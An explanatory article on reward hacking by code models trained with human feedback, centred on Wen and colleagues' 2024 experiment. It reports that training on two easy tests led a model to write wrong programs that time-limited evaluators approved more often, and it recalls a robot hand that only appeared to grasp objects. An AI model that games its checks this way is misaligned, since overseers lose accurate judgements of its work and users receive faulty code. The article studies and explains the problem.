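# Reward hacking of human-written unit tests by code models trained with human feedback

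## Training a code model on human judgements

A code model is a language model trained to write computer programs. One way to improve it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and the model is trained further to produce outputs like the ones they approved. People often judge a program by running it on a few small examples, so a model trained for approval can learn to write programs that give right answers on the examples people tend to try and wrong answers elsewhere.

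Suppose an evaluator has ten minutes to decide whether a program is correct, the same limit that Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The program is supposed to find the smallest number of coins that add up to a given amount, using a given set of coin values. It takes the largest coin that fits, subtracts it, and repeats until nothing is left. The evaluator tests it with ordinary American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, and it correctly returns three coins for 7 cents, two for 30 cents and three for 40 cents. The code is short and looks sensible, so the evaluator approves it with minutes to spare.

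The program is wrong. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4 and an amount of 6, it uses three coins (4, 1 and 1) when two 3s would do. The evaluator was not obviously careless, because with American coins, taking the largest coin first gives the best answer for every amount. A hundred more tests with those coins would not have exposed the flaw. Only an unusual set of coins does, and a person who thinks of trying one probably half suspects the flaw already.

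### What a passed test establishes

Each of those three checks was a unit test, meaning here an input to a program together with the output it should give. Software engineers use the term more broadly, for any test of a small piece of a program on its own. If the evaluator worked out the expected output correctly and the program gives a different one, the program is wrong.

Passing a test proves much less than failing one. In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can be very effective at revealing bugs but is "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". His remedy was to build a proof of correctness alongside the program. Taken literally, his statement is a little too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a test does rule out a bug on the input tested, and that testing every possible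 input proves the program correct. If the coin program only had to handle American coins and amounts under a dollar, 99 tests would be enough, but if it has to accept any coins and any amount, no one can test every input.

A few passed tests are a sample of a program's behaviour, and their value as evidence depends on how common errors are and how the evaluator chose the inputs. An error that affects half of all inputs will escape three randomly chosen tests only one time in eight, but one that affects 1% of inputs will escape them 97% of the time. Evaluators also don't choose inputs at random. They need to know the right answer before they can check the program's, so they tend to choose inputs they can work out in their heads.

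### From judgements to a trained model

RLHF was first developed on tasks unlike coding. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project with DeepMind, a person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked whichever looked closer to a backflip. The system fitted a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to any piece of behaviour, to those choices and then trained the robot to raise that number. Training took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice. According to DeepMind (2017), the person has to review around 0.1 per cent of the system's behaviour. This makes the method practical, but it also means that the reward function, which imitates the person's judgement, scores nearly everything the system does.

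Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, in three steps that became the standard recipe:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.
2. The contractors compared several of the model's outputs for the same request and ranked them. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Given any request and response, it returns a single number.
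3. The language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring responses became more likely.

In the third step, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts from where it started. They can also repeat steps two and three, with people comparing outputs from the newer model. However, most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues used came from models that had not yet been through step three.

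A learned model can stand in for human judgement, but so can any automatic rule that roughly reproduces people's verdicts. Wen and colleagues used such a rule to judge programs.

By 2026 RLHF had become one stage of training among several. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. For code, the check can consist of running unit tests prepared in advance, so a developer with a thorough set of tests can do without human evaluators for that part of the training. Human judgement is used where nobody has written such tests, or where people want something from the code that tests don't capture. Prepared tests don't solve the underlying problem, though. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues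 that human comparisons, judgements by other AI models and automatic checks all reduce a complex goal to a simple score, so quite different outputs can receive the same score. For example, the coin program and a correct program both pass three tests out of three.

### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues define three separate quantities that people sometimes conflate when they talk about "the reward". Each is a function that takes a request and an output and returns a number.

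The true reward, written R*, stands for what the developers want. For a program that is correctness. Establishing it properly tends to take experts without a time limit, which makes it too expensive to compute for every output during training. (In their experiment it is 1 if the program passes every test in a large prepared set and 0 otherwise, which is itself an approximation, but a far stricter one than three quick tries.)

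The human reward is the judgement of an actual evaluator, usually one person with limited time, so it reflects that person's weaknesses. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that evaluators overlook subtle errors and approve flawed responses that are assertive, flattering or long.

The training reward is an automatic substitute for the human reward, and it is the only one of the three rewards that the training algorithm uses. The coin program has a true reward of 0 and a human reward of 1. If the substitute accurately reproduces the evaluator's judgements, the program's training reward is also 1.

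### How an evaluator's error enters the model and grows

If one evaluator wrongly approves a program and another wrongly rejects a similar one, the errors partly cancel when a reward model learns from both. Errors that many evaluators make in the same direction do more damage because they don't cancel in this way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how judging conditions that affect many raters alike can shift the recorded labels, then the learned reward, and then the model's behaviour. The paper presents this process as plausible but does not measure it in code. A short time limit seems to be such a condition, since it pushes every evaluator towards the same few easy tests.

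Optimisation then makes the error matter more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out for a different fault, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, but the first half of their argument applies to any unwanted feature of an output. They start from the usual training goal, which is to raise the reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the initial model. In the ideal case that goal has an exact solution:

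new probability of an output = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β measures how strongly training pushes towards reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In this picture, training reweights what the model was already inclined to write, making outputs with more reward more likely at the expense of those with less. If a fault is overrepresented among the high-reward outputs, it becomes more common.

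To illustrate this with invented numbers for the coin problem, suppose that 20 per cent of the initial model's programs are correct, 30 per cent use the take-the-largest rule, and 50 per cent are broken in ways that any test reveals. In both cases, the training reward is 1 for a take-the-largest program and 0 for a broken one. A correct program gets 1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, perhaps because correct solutions to this problem are longer and evaluators who can't follow the code sometimes mark them down.

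| Reward for a correct program | β | Correct | Take-the-largest | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 (no training) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 35% | 53% | 12% |
| 1 | 10 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8% | 92% | 0% |

In the first case, the stand-in gives a correct program and a take-the-largest program the same score, so both become more common at the same rate and the model improves. But among the wrong programs, the share that would get past the evaluator rises from three in eight before training to about four in five at β = 2, because training removes the errors that people catch and leaves the ones they miss. The second case is worse. Correct programs become more common at first and then nearly vanish, because of a modest bias in the evaluators' verdicts.

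Lambert calls that rise and fall over-optimisation and distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model may still score well on new examples under the training reward, but that reward only approximates what people wanted. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

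The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which real algorithms only approximate. It also implies that training cannot promote a kind of program that the initial model would never write. Shapira and colleagues therefore hold that optimisation amplifies an existing bias rather than creating one, and they look for the source of the bias in the reward, and ultimately in the people who supplied the comparisons.

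Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) defines it almost equivalently, as behaviour that diverges from the intended objective as a result of optimising a proxy for it. Some formal definitions also require the true reward to fall. The first definition does not require an intention to cheat. In the table, the take-the-largest program spreads because it scores well, and the arithmetic would be the same whatever the model represented about evaluators, if anything.

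### Fooling the score and fooling the person

A model can raise its training reward in ways that would not fool a human reader. Wen and colleagues cite a language model trained to summarise text with ROUGE as its reward. ROUGE is an automatic count of the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The model got high scores with barely readable summaries, but anyone who read them could see that they were bad and decline to use them.

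Fooling a human evaluator is harder than exploiting a training reward, for reasons that Wen and colleagues set out. Training rewards have often been simple, with correspondingly simple flaws. The model also gets direct feedback from the training reward thousands of times but none from the later evaluator, so any trick it learns must work on a judge it never trained against. If the training reward consists of a few fixed tests, a program could earn full marks by special-casing, which means recognising those inputs and returning the expected outputs without solving the problem. An evaluator who made up a fresh test would catch this immediately. The take-the-largest program, however, passes fresh tests as long as they are of the usual kind.

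The more faithfully a training reward copies human judgement, including its mistakes, the more likely it is that an output which exploits the reward will also get past people. Asking people again during training helps with tricks they can recognise, since those lose approval in the next round, but people will approve the tricks they can't recognise again. Wang and colleagues similarly observe that models and their evaluators adapt to each other, and say this often stabilises blind spots that it might have removed.

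In the 2017 work, human evaluators had already approved behaviour that was wrong. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed itself between the camera and the object so that it only looked as if it were grasping. The evaluators were judging depth from a flat picture. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, but someone first had to notice the error.

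This is also why fooling the person is the worse failure. In its account of the same project, DeepMind called a person's ability to spot and correct undesired behaviour a crucial part of any safety system, and people can only reject outputs they recognise as bad. A program that gets past the evaluator goes into use, and its approval may also count as evidence that the training worked. Developers usually discover that a score is no longer informative by reading a sample of programs themselves. But as Wen and colleagues point out, developers are people too, and a program that misleads an evaluator may well mislead them.

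## Evaluators' own tests and the benchmark's original tests

Wen and colleagues scored each program twice. The human reward came from an evaluator who could enter their own tests, and the true reward came from the tests supplied with APPS, a public collection of programming problems. A program misleads the evaluator when it passes the evaluator's tests but fails the APPS tests, so how often this happens depends partly on how the two sets of tests differ.

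In a pilot study, the researchers found that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all simple and none with complex values such as large integers. They then designed the training reward to imitate this kind of testing. By their count, an APPS problem comes with 34 tests on average.

| | Evaluator-written tests | Benchmark tests in APPS |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | A student of computer science or electronic engineering | People preparing the problem for a coding website |
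| Time | Ten minutes, including reading the problem and the code | No limit |
| Number | 2.4 per program in the pilot study | 34 per problem on average |
| Inputs | Small and simple | Chosen to cover the range of possible inputs |
| Expected outputs | The evaluator works them out | Supplied with the problem |
| When | After seeing the program | Before the program exists |
| Reuse | New tests for each program | The same tests for every program |

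Evaluators have an advantage in writing their tests after seeing the program. One who notices that the coin program always takes the largest coin first can choose a set of coins for which that rule fails, whereas a fixed set of tests is the same for every program. But the evaluator has to understand the code to do this, and people also make mistakes in the tests they write. While training their evaluators, Wen and colleagues dropped some who entered inputs in the wrong format and then marked the program wrong.

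### APPS and its two scores

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, such as Codeforces and Kattis. The easiest involve tasks such as counting the vowels in a word, and the hardest come from advanced school and university competitions. The collection has 131,777 tests. Half of the problems are for training models and half for testing them. The testing half averages 21.2 tests per problem, and the training half only about five. Wen and colleagues' figure of 34 probably reflects the particular problems they used. The number of tests also varies widely between problems, and some in the testing half have only two.

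Hendrycks and colleagues score a model in two ways. Suppose it writes one program for each of N problems:

test case average = (1/N) × the sum, over all problems, of (tests passed ÷ tests supplied)

strict accuracy = (number of problems on which the program passes every test) ÷ N

A program that passes 33 of a problem's 34 tests scores 0.97 on that problem under the test case average and 0 under strict accuracy. GPT-Neo, the best model in the 2021 comparison, had a test case average of 14.7% on the introductory problems and a strict accuracy of 3.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues included the average because models at the time solved so few problems completely that strict accuracy alone could have hidden their progress.

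The strict score is the relevant one for deciding whether a program is correct, and Wen and colleagues' true reward applies the same rule to a single program. The average can give programs credit even when they haven't partly solved the problem. For example, if a problem has a yes-or-no answer, a program that always prints NO passes every test whose answer is NO. The average is also a poor guide to whether a person will catch a program's error, because it doesn't distinguish a program that fails on ordinary inputs from one that fails equally often on unusual ones.

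### How people choose test inputs

Evaluators would probably prefer ordinary inputs even if they didn't have to work out the right answers themselves. Psychologists call this habit positive test strategy. People check a hypothesis on cases where they expect it to hold, even when other cases would be more likely to refute it. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which people protect a belief they already hold. An evaluator looking at a new program may have no belief to protect, only the hypothesis that the program works, and the obvious way to test that is to try a normal input.

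Software researchers have found that people tend to check that a program works more than they try to make it fail. Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues reported in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (1993) that testers ran about four times as many tests meant to show that a program works as tests that challenge it. In two experiments described in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (1994), Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues found that people mostly tested what the specification said the software should do and neglected what it didn't mention. This bias was weaker among more expert testers and those with a more complete specification, but neither factor removed it. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of the research, links confirmation bias in testing to more defects in finished software.

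*How do students test software units?* (Bijlsma, Doorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a task quite like that of Wen and colleagues' evaluators. In the study, 31 first-year computing students who could program but had never had a lesson on testing were asked to write tests for four short functions and to say whether three of the functions were correct. One function was supposed to find the longest run of days below freezing in a list of temperatures, but it counted one day too few if the list began with frost. Eleven students wrote a single test for it, such as "One test case with at least one temperature below zero". Such a test misses the fault if the frost comes in the middle of the list. Of the 22 students who gave a verdict on this function, half said it was correct. Some students reused the examples in the exercise text as their tests. Even so, 79% of the students agreed that they test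 programs by systematically checking all possible inputs.

Another function applied the take-the-largest rule to euro coins, for which the rule is correct, but 13 of the 23 students who gave a verdict said the program was wrong. So people who test badly can also reject correct programs. These students were beginners, whereas Wen and colleagues recruited experienced Python programmers, so the error rates may not carry over. The habit of testing ordinary inputs probably does carry over, given what Leventhal and Teasley found among skilled testers.

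Bijlsma and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Edwards and Shams of the tests that students wrote for a course assignment. On average, the tests exercised 95.4% of the branches (the alternative paths through the code) in the students' own programs but caught only 13.6% of the faults present across the whole class's programs. About 90% of the students had written very similar tests. For a model trained on human approval, that similarity may matter more than the low detection rate. Varied tests would eventually expose a wrong program, but if evaluators all try much the same inputs, a program that gets past one evaluator will probably get past the next.

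*What leads to a confirmatory or disconfirmatory behavior*, a study of dedicated testing teams in one setting, names time pressure as a factor that promotes confirming tests and experience as one that works against them. More time alone might not help much, however. Bijlsma and colleagues' students spent an average of two to seven minutes on each exercise, which the researchers thought remarkably short.

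In everyday use, people often check code less than the evaluators did with their 2.4 tests per program. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collected scientists' accounts of checking AI-written code, and most described running the code and looking at the output. Only 14 accounts, or 2.8%, mentioned any automated testing. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), three participants accepted a mostly correct suggestion without looking at enough of its behaviour, and one of them never ran the code.

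### A fault that no short test can expose

In one of the problems that Wen and colleagues' evaluators saw, cinema tickets cost 25, and each customer in a queue pays with a single note of 25, 50 or 100. The clerk starts with no money and must serve the customers in order. The program has to print YES if the clerk can give everyone the right change and NO otherwise.

In an invented example, an incorrect program keeps count of the notes in a till. When a customer pays with a 100 and needs 75 back, the program hands over three 25s if it has them, and otherwise a 50 and a 25. It should try the 50 and the 25 first, because 50s can only be used as change for a 100, and 25s are also needed as change for a 50.

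An evaluator might try these queues:

- 25 25 50 (YES)
- 25 100 (NO)
- 25 25 25 100 (YES)
- 25 25 50 100 (YES)

These four tests are sensible. They include a queue that can't be served and both ways of giving change for a 100. The program passes all four but fails on the queue 25 25 25 25 50 100 50. The table leaves out the 100 notes because they are never given as change.

| Customer pays | Till under the wrong program | Till under the careful rule |
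|---|---|---|
| 25, four times | four 25s | four 25s |
| 50 | three 25s, one 50 | three 25s, one 50 |
| 100 | one 50 | two 25s |
| 50 | no 25 to give back, so it prints NO | one 25, one 50, so the answer is YES |

No queue of six or fewer customers can reveal the fault. If the program prints YES, it has found a way to give everyone change, so YES must be right. It is wrong only if it prints NO when a better choice of notes would have worked.

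The program makes a bad choice only when a customer pays with a 100 while the till holds at least three 25s and one 50. The customer who paid with that 50 received a 25 in change, so at least four earlier customers must have paid with a 25. The customer with the 100 is therefore at least sixth in the queue. That customer still gets the right change, so the program can't fail before the seventh customer.

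There are 1,092 possible queues of one to six customers, and an evaluator could try every one of them without finding anything wrong. Of the 2,187 possible queues of seven, exactly four expose the fault. (The first five customers pay with four 25s and one 50, in any order that doesn't start with the 50. Then come a 100 and a 50.)

Longer queues alone aren't enough either. The original problem allows up to 100,000 customers, but if their notes are random and equally common, the clerk will almost always run out of 25s early. The right answer is then NO, which the wrong program also prints. To catch the error, a test has to be long enough and leave the clerk with barely enough change.

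*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a program that is too slow. The task is to add up the distances from every point of a branching network, called a tree, to its root. Walking every path separately works well on random trees, because they tend to be shallow, but takes far too long when the tree is a single long chain. Someone who prepares a competition problem has time to think of tempting mistakes and write a test for each, and these tests are much of what the benchmark adds. An evaluator who tests only with small inputs will miss this kind of error almost entirely, because small inputs hardly ever reveal slowness.

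### What a few passed tests are worth

Suppose a program gives the right output on a share p of the inputs that a particular tester would choose. If the tester picks k inputs independently, the program passes all of them with probability

p^k

A program that is right on 90% of a tester's inputs passes three tests 73% of the time and 34 tests about 3% of the time. Writing more tests therefore helps as long as p, the share of inputs the program gets right, stays the same. But p depends on the tester as well as the program. If an evaluator only thinks of queues with up to six customers, the ticket program has p = 1 and passes all of that evaluator's tests, however many there are. If a tenth of the benchmark's tests contain a queue that exposes the fault, p is 0.9 there, and the program will probably fail. A program that is right on 99% of an evaluator's inputs and 50% of the benchmark's would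 pass 34 of the evaluator's tests 71% of the time but three of the benchmark's tests only 13% of the time, so the three benchmark tests would be more likely to expose its faults.

Independence means that, for a given program, passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Evaluators don't choose inputs independently. Someone who has tried 25 25 50 may well try 25 25 25 50 next, and a program that handles the first queue will nearly always handle the second, so the two tests provide little more evidence than one.

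Another mistake is to use an average p for all wrong programs, which understates how many get through whenever programs differ in p. Suppose half of the wrong programs fail every test an evaluator would try, and the other half, like the ticket program, pass every one. Half of the wrong programs would then pass whether the evaluator wrote three tests or thirty, but the formula with the average p of 0.5 predicts that only one in eight would pass three tests.

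Training against similar tests makes this much worse, because it favours wrong programs with a high p. In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator sees equal numbers of correct and wrong programs and runs three independent tests on each. Correct programs always pass. Before training, the wrong programs give the right output on 30% of the kind of inputs the evaluator uses. Fewer than 3% of them pass all three tests, so a program that passes is almost certainly correct. After training, the wrong programs are right on 95% of such inputs, so 86% of them pass, and a program that has passed all three tests is wrong 46% of the time.

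The evaluator has done the same work and seen the same result, but that result is now very weak evidence that the program is correct. Experience makes the problem worse, because evaluators who learned from the earlier programs that three passes are good evidence will keep believing it.

### When the benchmark is wrong

The benchmark's tests are also a finite sample, and wrong programs sometimes pass all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues checked this by hand for the problems with the fewest tests. GPT-Neo's programs passed on 12 of the 890 problems with two tests, and 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. Of the 6 programs that passed on problems with three tests, 1 was wrong. The researchers concluded that the problem was small, because 8 is less than 1% of all the wrong programs written for the two-test problems. However, the share of passing programs that are wrong is a better measure of how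 far to trust a pass.

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, measured that second fraction on a larger scale. AlphaCode was DeepMind's system for solving competition problems. The researchers examined one passing program from one of their models for each of 50 APPS problems, and estimated that 60% were wrong. Including programs that were correct but too slow raised the figure to 70%. For HumanEval, a set of simpler exercises with about eight tests each, 30% were wrong. These estimates are rough because each sample had only 50 programs.

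The 60% also depends on how the researchers obtained the programs. Their model wrote 10,000 programs for each APPS problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed. By the formula above, a program that is right on 70% of the benchmark's inputs has about one chance in 1,800 of passing 21 independent tests, so among 10,000 such programs five or six should pass. Selecting the programs that pass from so many is itself a way of optimising against the tests. He and colleagues repeat the figure as if it applied to any program that passes the APPS tests, but a model that writes one program per problem would probably have a lower rate.

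Competition websites use more thorough tests than those in the public datasets. Li et al. point out that Codeforces truncates the display of tests longer than about 400 characters, so anyone who copies tests from the site loses the long ones. He et al. found that for most competition problems the human-written tests are proprietary and can't be copied at all.

Li and colleagues therefore made more tests for their own dataset, CodeContests. They changed existing inputs slightly, for example by raising a number or swapping two letters, ran 30 correct programs on each new input, and kept the input if all 30 gave the same output. They also removed problems that still had too few tests. The average number of tests per problem rose from about 12 to about 204, and the share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%. The new tests were less effective at catching slow programs, and 46%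 of passing programs were still either wrong or too slow.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how the number of tests affects scores on *OJBench*, their benchmark of 232 problems from Chinese and international competitions, with about 32 tests each. They scored models using smaller and larger portions of those tests, and every model's score fell as the number of tests grew, including those of the strongest models they tried. A score that requires passing every test can't rise when someone adds a test, but it could have stayed level. The fall means that the smaller sets were letting wrong programs through.

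The human false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that human evaluators approve. When APPS is the standard for correctness, this rate covers only programs that failed at least one APPS test. A wrong program that passes all of the tests counts as correct, so it is excluded from the rate and inflates the model's correctness score.

If the benchmark fails a correct program, an evaluator who rightly approves it is counted as fooled. This would distort that rate more than the benchmark passing an incorrect program. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that it doesn't happen, because so many people have used the websites' tests. The assumption is weakest for problems with several acceptable answers, where a simple comparison with one expected output can reject a correct program. A separate study by He and colleagues found that about a quarter of the problems in its dataset needed a special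 checking function for this reason.

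## The 2024 experiment: design and results

Wen and colleagues used an automatic rule to simulate human evaluators while training their code model. A learned reward model needs thousands of human verdicts, and they had no collection of that size for programs, though they had 8,525 verdicts for one of their question-answering experiments. People took part only before training, in the pilot study that gave the researchers the idea for the rule, and afterwards, when they judged the finished models' programs.

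The rule gives a program a training reward of 1 if it passes the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. To rank the tests, the researchers sampled programs from the initial model and treated a test as simpler if more of those programs passed it.

The ranking depends on which tests the initial model's programs tend to pass, and a person might not consider those tests simple. In the cinema ticket problem, suppose the queue has 50,000 customers and the first one pays with a 100 note. The clerk has no change, so the answer is NO, and any program that checks the first note gets it right. The initial model's samples might well pass this test more often than any other, but no evaluator would type in a list of 50,000 notes.

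The training has the form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with an unusually weak check. Wen and colleagues call it RLHF because the check stands in for human evaluation. How well the results apply to models trained on real human judgments therefore depends on how closely the check matches those judgments.

### How closely the rule matches human verdicts

The researchers tested this after training, using the verdicts from their main study. They calculated Pearson correlations, which are 1 when two sets of verdicts always agree and 0 when one set doesn't help predict the other. The last column of the table converts each correlation to a rate of agreement, assuming for simplicity that each judge or rule approves half of the programs.

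| Verdicts compared | Correlation | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two human evaluators | 0.63 | about 82% |
| Training reward and a human evaluator | 0.59 | about 80% |
| True reward and a human evaluator | 0.49 | about 75% |

Two easy tests thus predict an evaluator's verdict almost as well as a second evaluator would. They predict it better than the program's actual correctness does, as would be expected if evaluators mostly try a few simple inputs. This is good evidence that the rule is a reasonable stand-in for an evaluator's verdict.

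However, the correlation covers all programs, including easy cases that everyone gets right, such as a program that crashes on any input. The experiment is about wrong programs that pass the two easy tests, and a single overall figure can't show how often people and the rule agree on those.

The rule also ignores the code itself. An evaluator who spots a mistake while reading the code will reject a program that the rule would reward. Real human feedback would have discouraged some of those programs, so a model trained on it might have learned to mislead people less than this one did. It might instead have learned to hide its mistakes from readers as well, and the experiment doesn't show which would have happened.

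### Training the two models

The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an openly available code model with about seven billion parameters, to imitate the reference solutions to 2,148 APPS problems. This produced the initial model.

Wen and colleagues then trained the model on 2,165 problems with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This algorithm repeatedly samples programs from the model, makes those that scored better than expected more likely and those that scored worse less likely, and limits how much the model can change in one step. The only reward for correctness came from the two easy tests. They later released the trained model on the Hugging Face page *Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

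The initial model was not very good at these problems. In a later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the released version on APPS and found that 35% of its programs were correct, a figure they describe as similar to the original one. (They also found that the training set-up had cut off the end of roughly a third of the problem descriptions.)

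### Ten evaluators and 250 problems

The researchers hired 20 evaluators, gave each one ten practice programs, and kept ten people. They dropped those who were careless or seemed to be pasting in answers from ChatGPT. Some of the remaining evaluators had taken part in programming competitions.

Evaluators had ten minutes with each program, during which they could read the problem and the code and run the program on their own inputs. The researchers disabled copying on the web page so that evaluators couldn't paste the code into a chatbot.

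Both models attempted the same 250 problems, but no evaluator saw the same problem twice. Otherwise, someone who had worked out a problem while judging one model's program would have had an advantage in judging the other's. The researchers assigned the problems at random and didn't tell the evaluators which model had written each program.

Evaluators chose one of five answers, from certain that the program was wrong to certain that it was correct. The researchers counted an answer as approval only if it put the chance of correctness above 50%, so "unsure" counted against the program. Pay depended on the answer:

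| Answer | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage evaluators from answering "unsure", and they warn against reading the answers as true probabilities. Claiming to be certain always has the highest expected payment, however weak the evidence. An evaluator with no idea whether a program is correct can expect $5 from a confident guess, $3 from a 75% answer and $2 from "unsure".

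This matters less for the main results, which use only the side each evaluator chose. Evaluators have an incentive to choose the side that seems more likely, whatever confidence they report.

### Which problems went into which figure

The researchers chose the 250 problems based on how the two models performed on them. They drew 200 from problems that both models solved or both failed, balancing the two groups, and the other 50 from problems that only one model solved.

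When models fail most of the time, a balanced sample contains too many solved problems, so the researchers reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and the error rate for the full range of problems.

As a hypothetical example, suppose evaluators approve 80% of a model's programs on problems that both models solved, 50% on problems that both failed and 60% on the rest. These groups make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the sample, so the approval rate is 64%. If they make up 25%, 55% and 20% of all problems, the reweighted rate is 59.5%.

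The human false positive rate uses only problems that both models got wrong. If training had helped the model solve the easier problems, its remaining failures would be on harder ones, where people may find errors more difficult to spot. Without this restriction, the false positive rate could have risen because the problems were harder rather than because the programs had changed.

The restriction also makes the sample small. If the 200 problems split evenly, both models failed about 100 of them. The real number may have been lower, because the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of programs out of 100, but would match 21 and 34 out of 71.

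The paper's formulas for the error rate and the false positive rate mistakenly compare the true reward with the training reward instead of with the human reward. The definitions in words are correct, and Wen and colleagues state that their main results use only real human verdicts.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

After training, evaluators approved the model's programs more often by 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct programs barely changed. The evaluators also made more mistakes:

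| | Initial model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved (human false positive rate) | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The approval rate rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4, while the programs' correctness stayed level. Approving more wrong programs raises the approval rate, and rejecting more correct ones lowers it, so approvals and errors could rise by nearly the same amount only if nearly all of the additional mistakes were approvals of wrong programs.

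If about 35% of the programs are correct, someone who rejects every program without looking at it is wrong 35% of the time. The evaluators' error rate was slightly lower than that with the initial model and clearly higher with the trained model, where it was not far from the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The comparison is a little unfair to the evaluators, because roughly half of the programs they saw were correct, and rejecting everything would have been wrong about half the time on that sample. But a developer who relied on such verdicts for the model's ordinary output would get the error rate in the table.

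Evaluators got worse results on the trained model's programs even though they put at least as much work into them. They spent 18 seconds longer on these programs and used most of their ten minutes for both models' programs. They also wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, and those tests differed more from one another, measured by how many characters would have to change to turn one test into another.

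When evaluators wrongly approved the trained model's programs, they mostly reported 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that people who know the problems are hard are reluctant to declare a program free of bugs. If so, the evaluators expressed their doubts even though claiming certainty paid more.

### How firm the numbers are

The researchers compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models to check whether a few gullible evaluators could have produced the result. Nine of the ten had a higher error rate on the trained model. A paired t-test, which accounts for the size of each evaluator's change as well as its direction, gave p = 0.049. If training had made no difference on average, a change at least this large would occur about one time in twenty.

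That is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Counting only whether each evaluator got better or worse gives a somewhat stronger result. If both outcomes were equally likely, at least nine out of ten evaluators would move in the same direction about 2% of the time.

Each of these individual error rates is based on few programs. Ten people shared 500 programs, so a typical evaluator judged about 25 from each model. Nobody saw the same problem twice, so by chance some evaluators will have had harder problems from one model than from the other.

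The 18.3-point rise in the false positive rate, from 29.6% to 47.9%, is also imprecise. Treating the verdicts as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 5 to 32 points with 100 programs from each model, and from about 3 to 34 points with 71. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, because the approval rate, the error rate and the individual evaluators' results all point the same way, but its size is much less certain.

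The experiment also used only one set of evaluators, all of them experienced. Wen and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest studying people with more or less skill. Professional testers with an hour per program might have caught many of these errors, and people who ran the code only once would presumably have caught fewer.

In the other half of the study, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage. In this half, the training reward came from reward models that the researchers had trained on human judgements. The false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with judgements collected for this task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. Wen and colleagues report that, with the general preferences, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. The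 critique in ICLR Blogposts describes a failed attempt to reproduce the training result with general preferences under corrected conditions. Although these findings appear to support the programming result strongly, it is therefore safer to judge the programming half on its own evidence.

### Training on all the tests

Wen and colleagues also trained a control model on the true reward. Evaluators judged its programs for 160 of the 250 problems.

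This time correctness went up. The false positive rate and approval both rose much less than they had with the two-test reward. On the programming task, evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence was better calibrated. The researchers conclude that their training code works and that the flaws in the training reward led the other model to mislead people.

An example with invented numbers illustrates why the two rewards lead to such different models. Of every 100 programs the initial model writes for a hard problem, 1 is correct, 10 are wrong but pass the two easy tests, and 89 fail at least one of those tests. Suppose training continues until the model writes only programs that earn the full reward, in the same proportions to one another as before.

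| | Correct | Wrong, but passes the two easy tests | Fails an easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Trained on the two easy tests | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Trained on all the tests | 100% | 0% | 0% |

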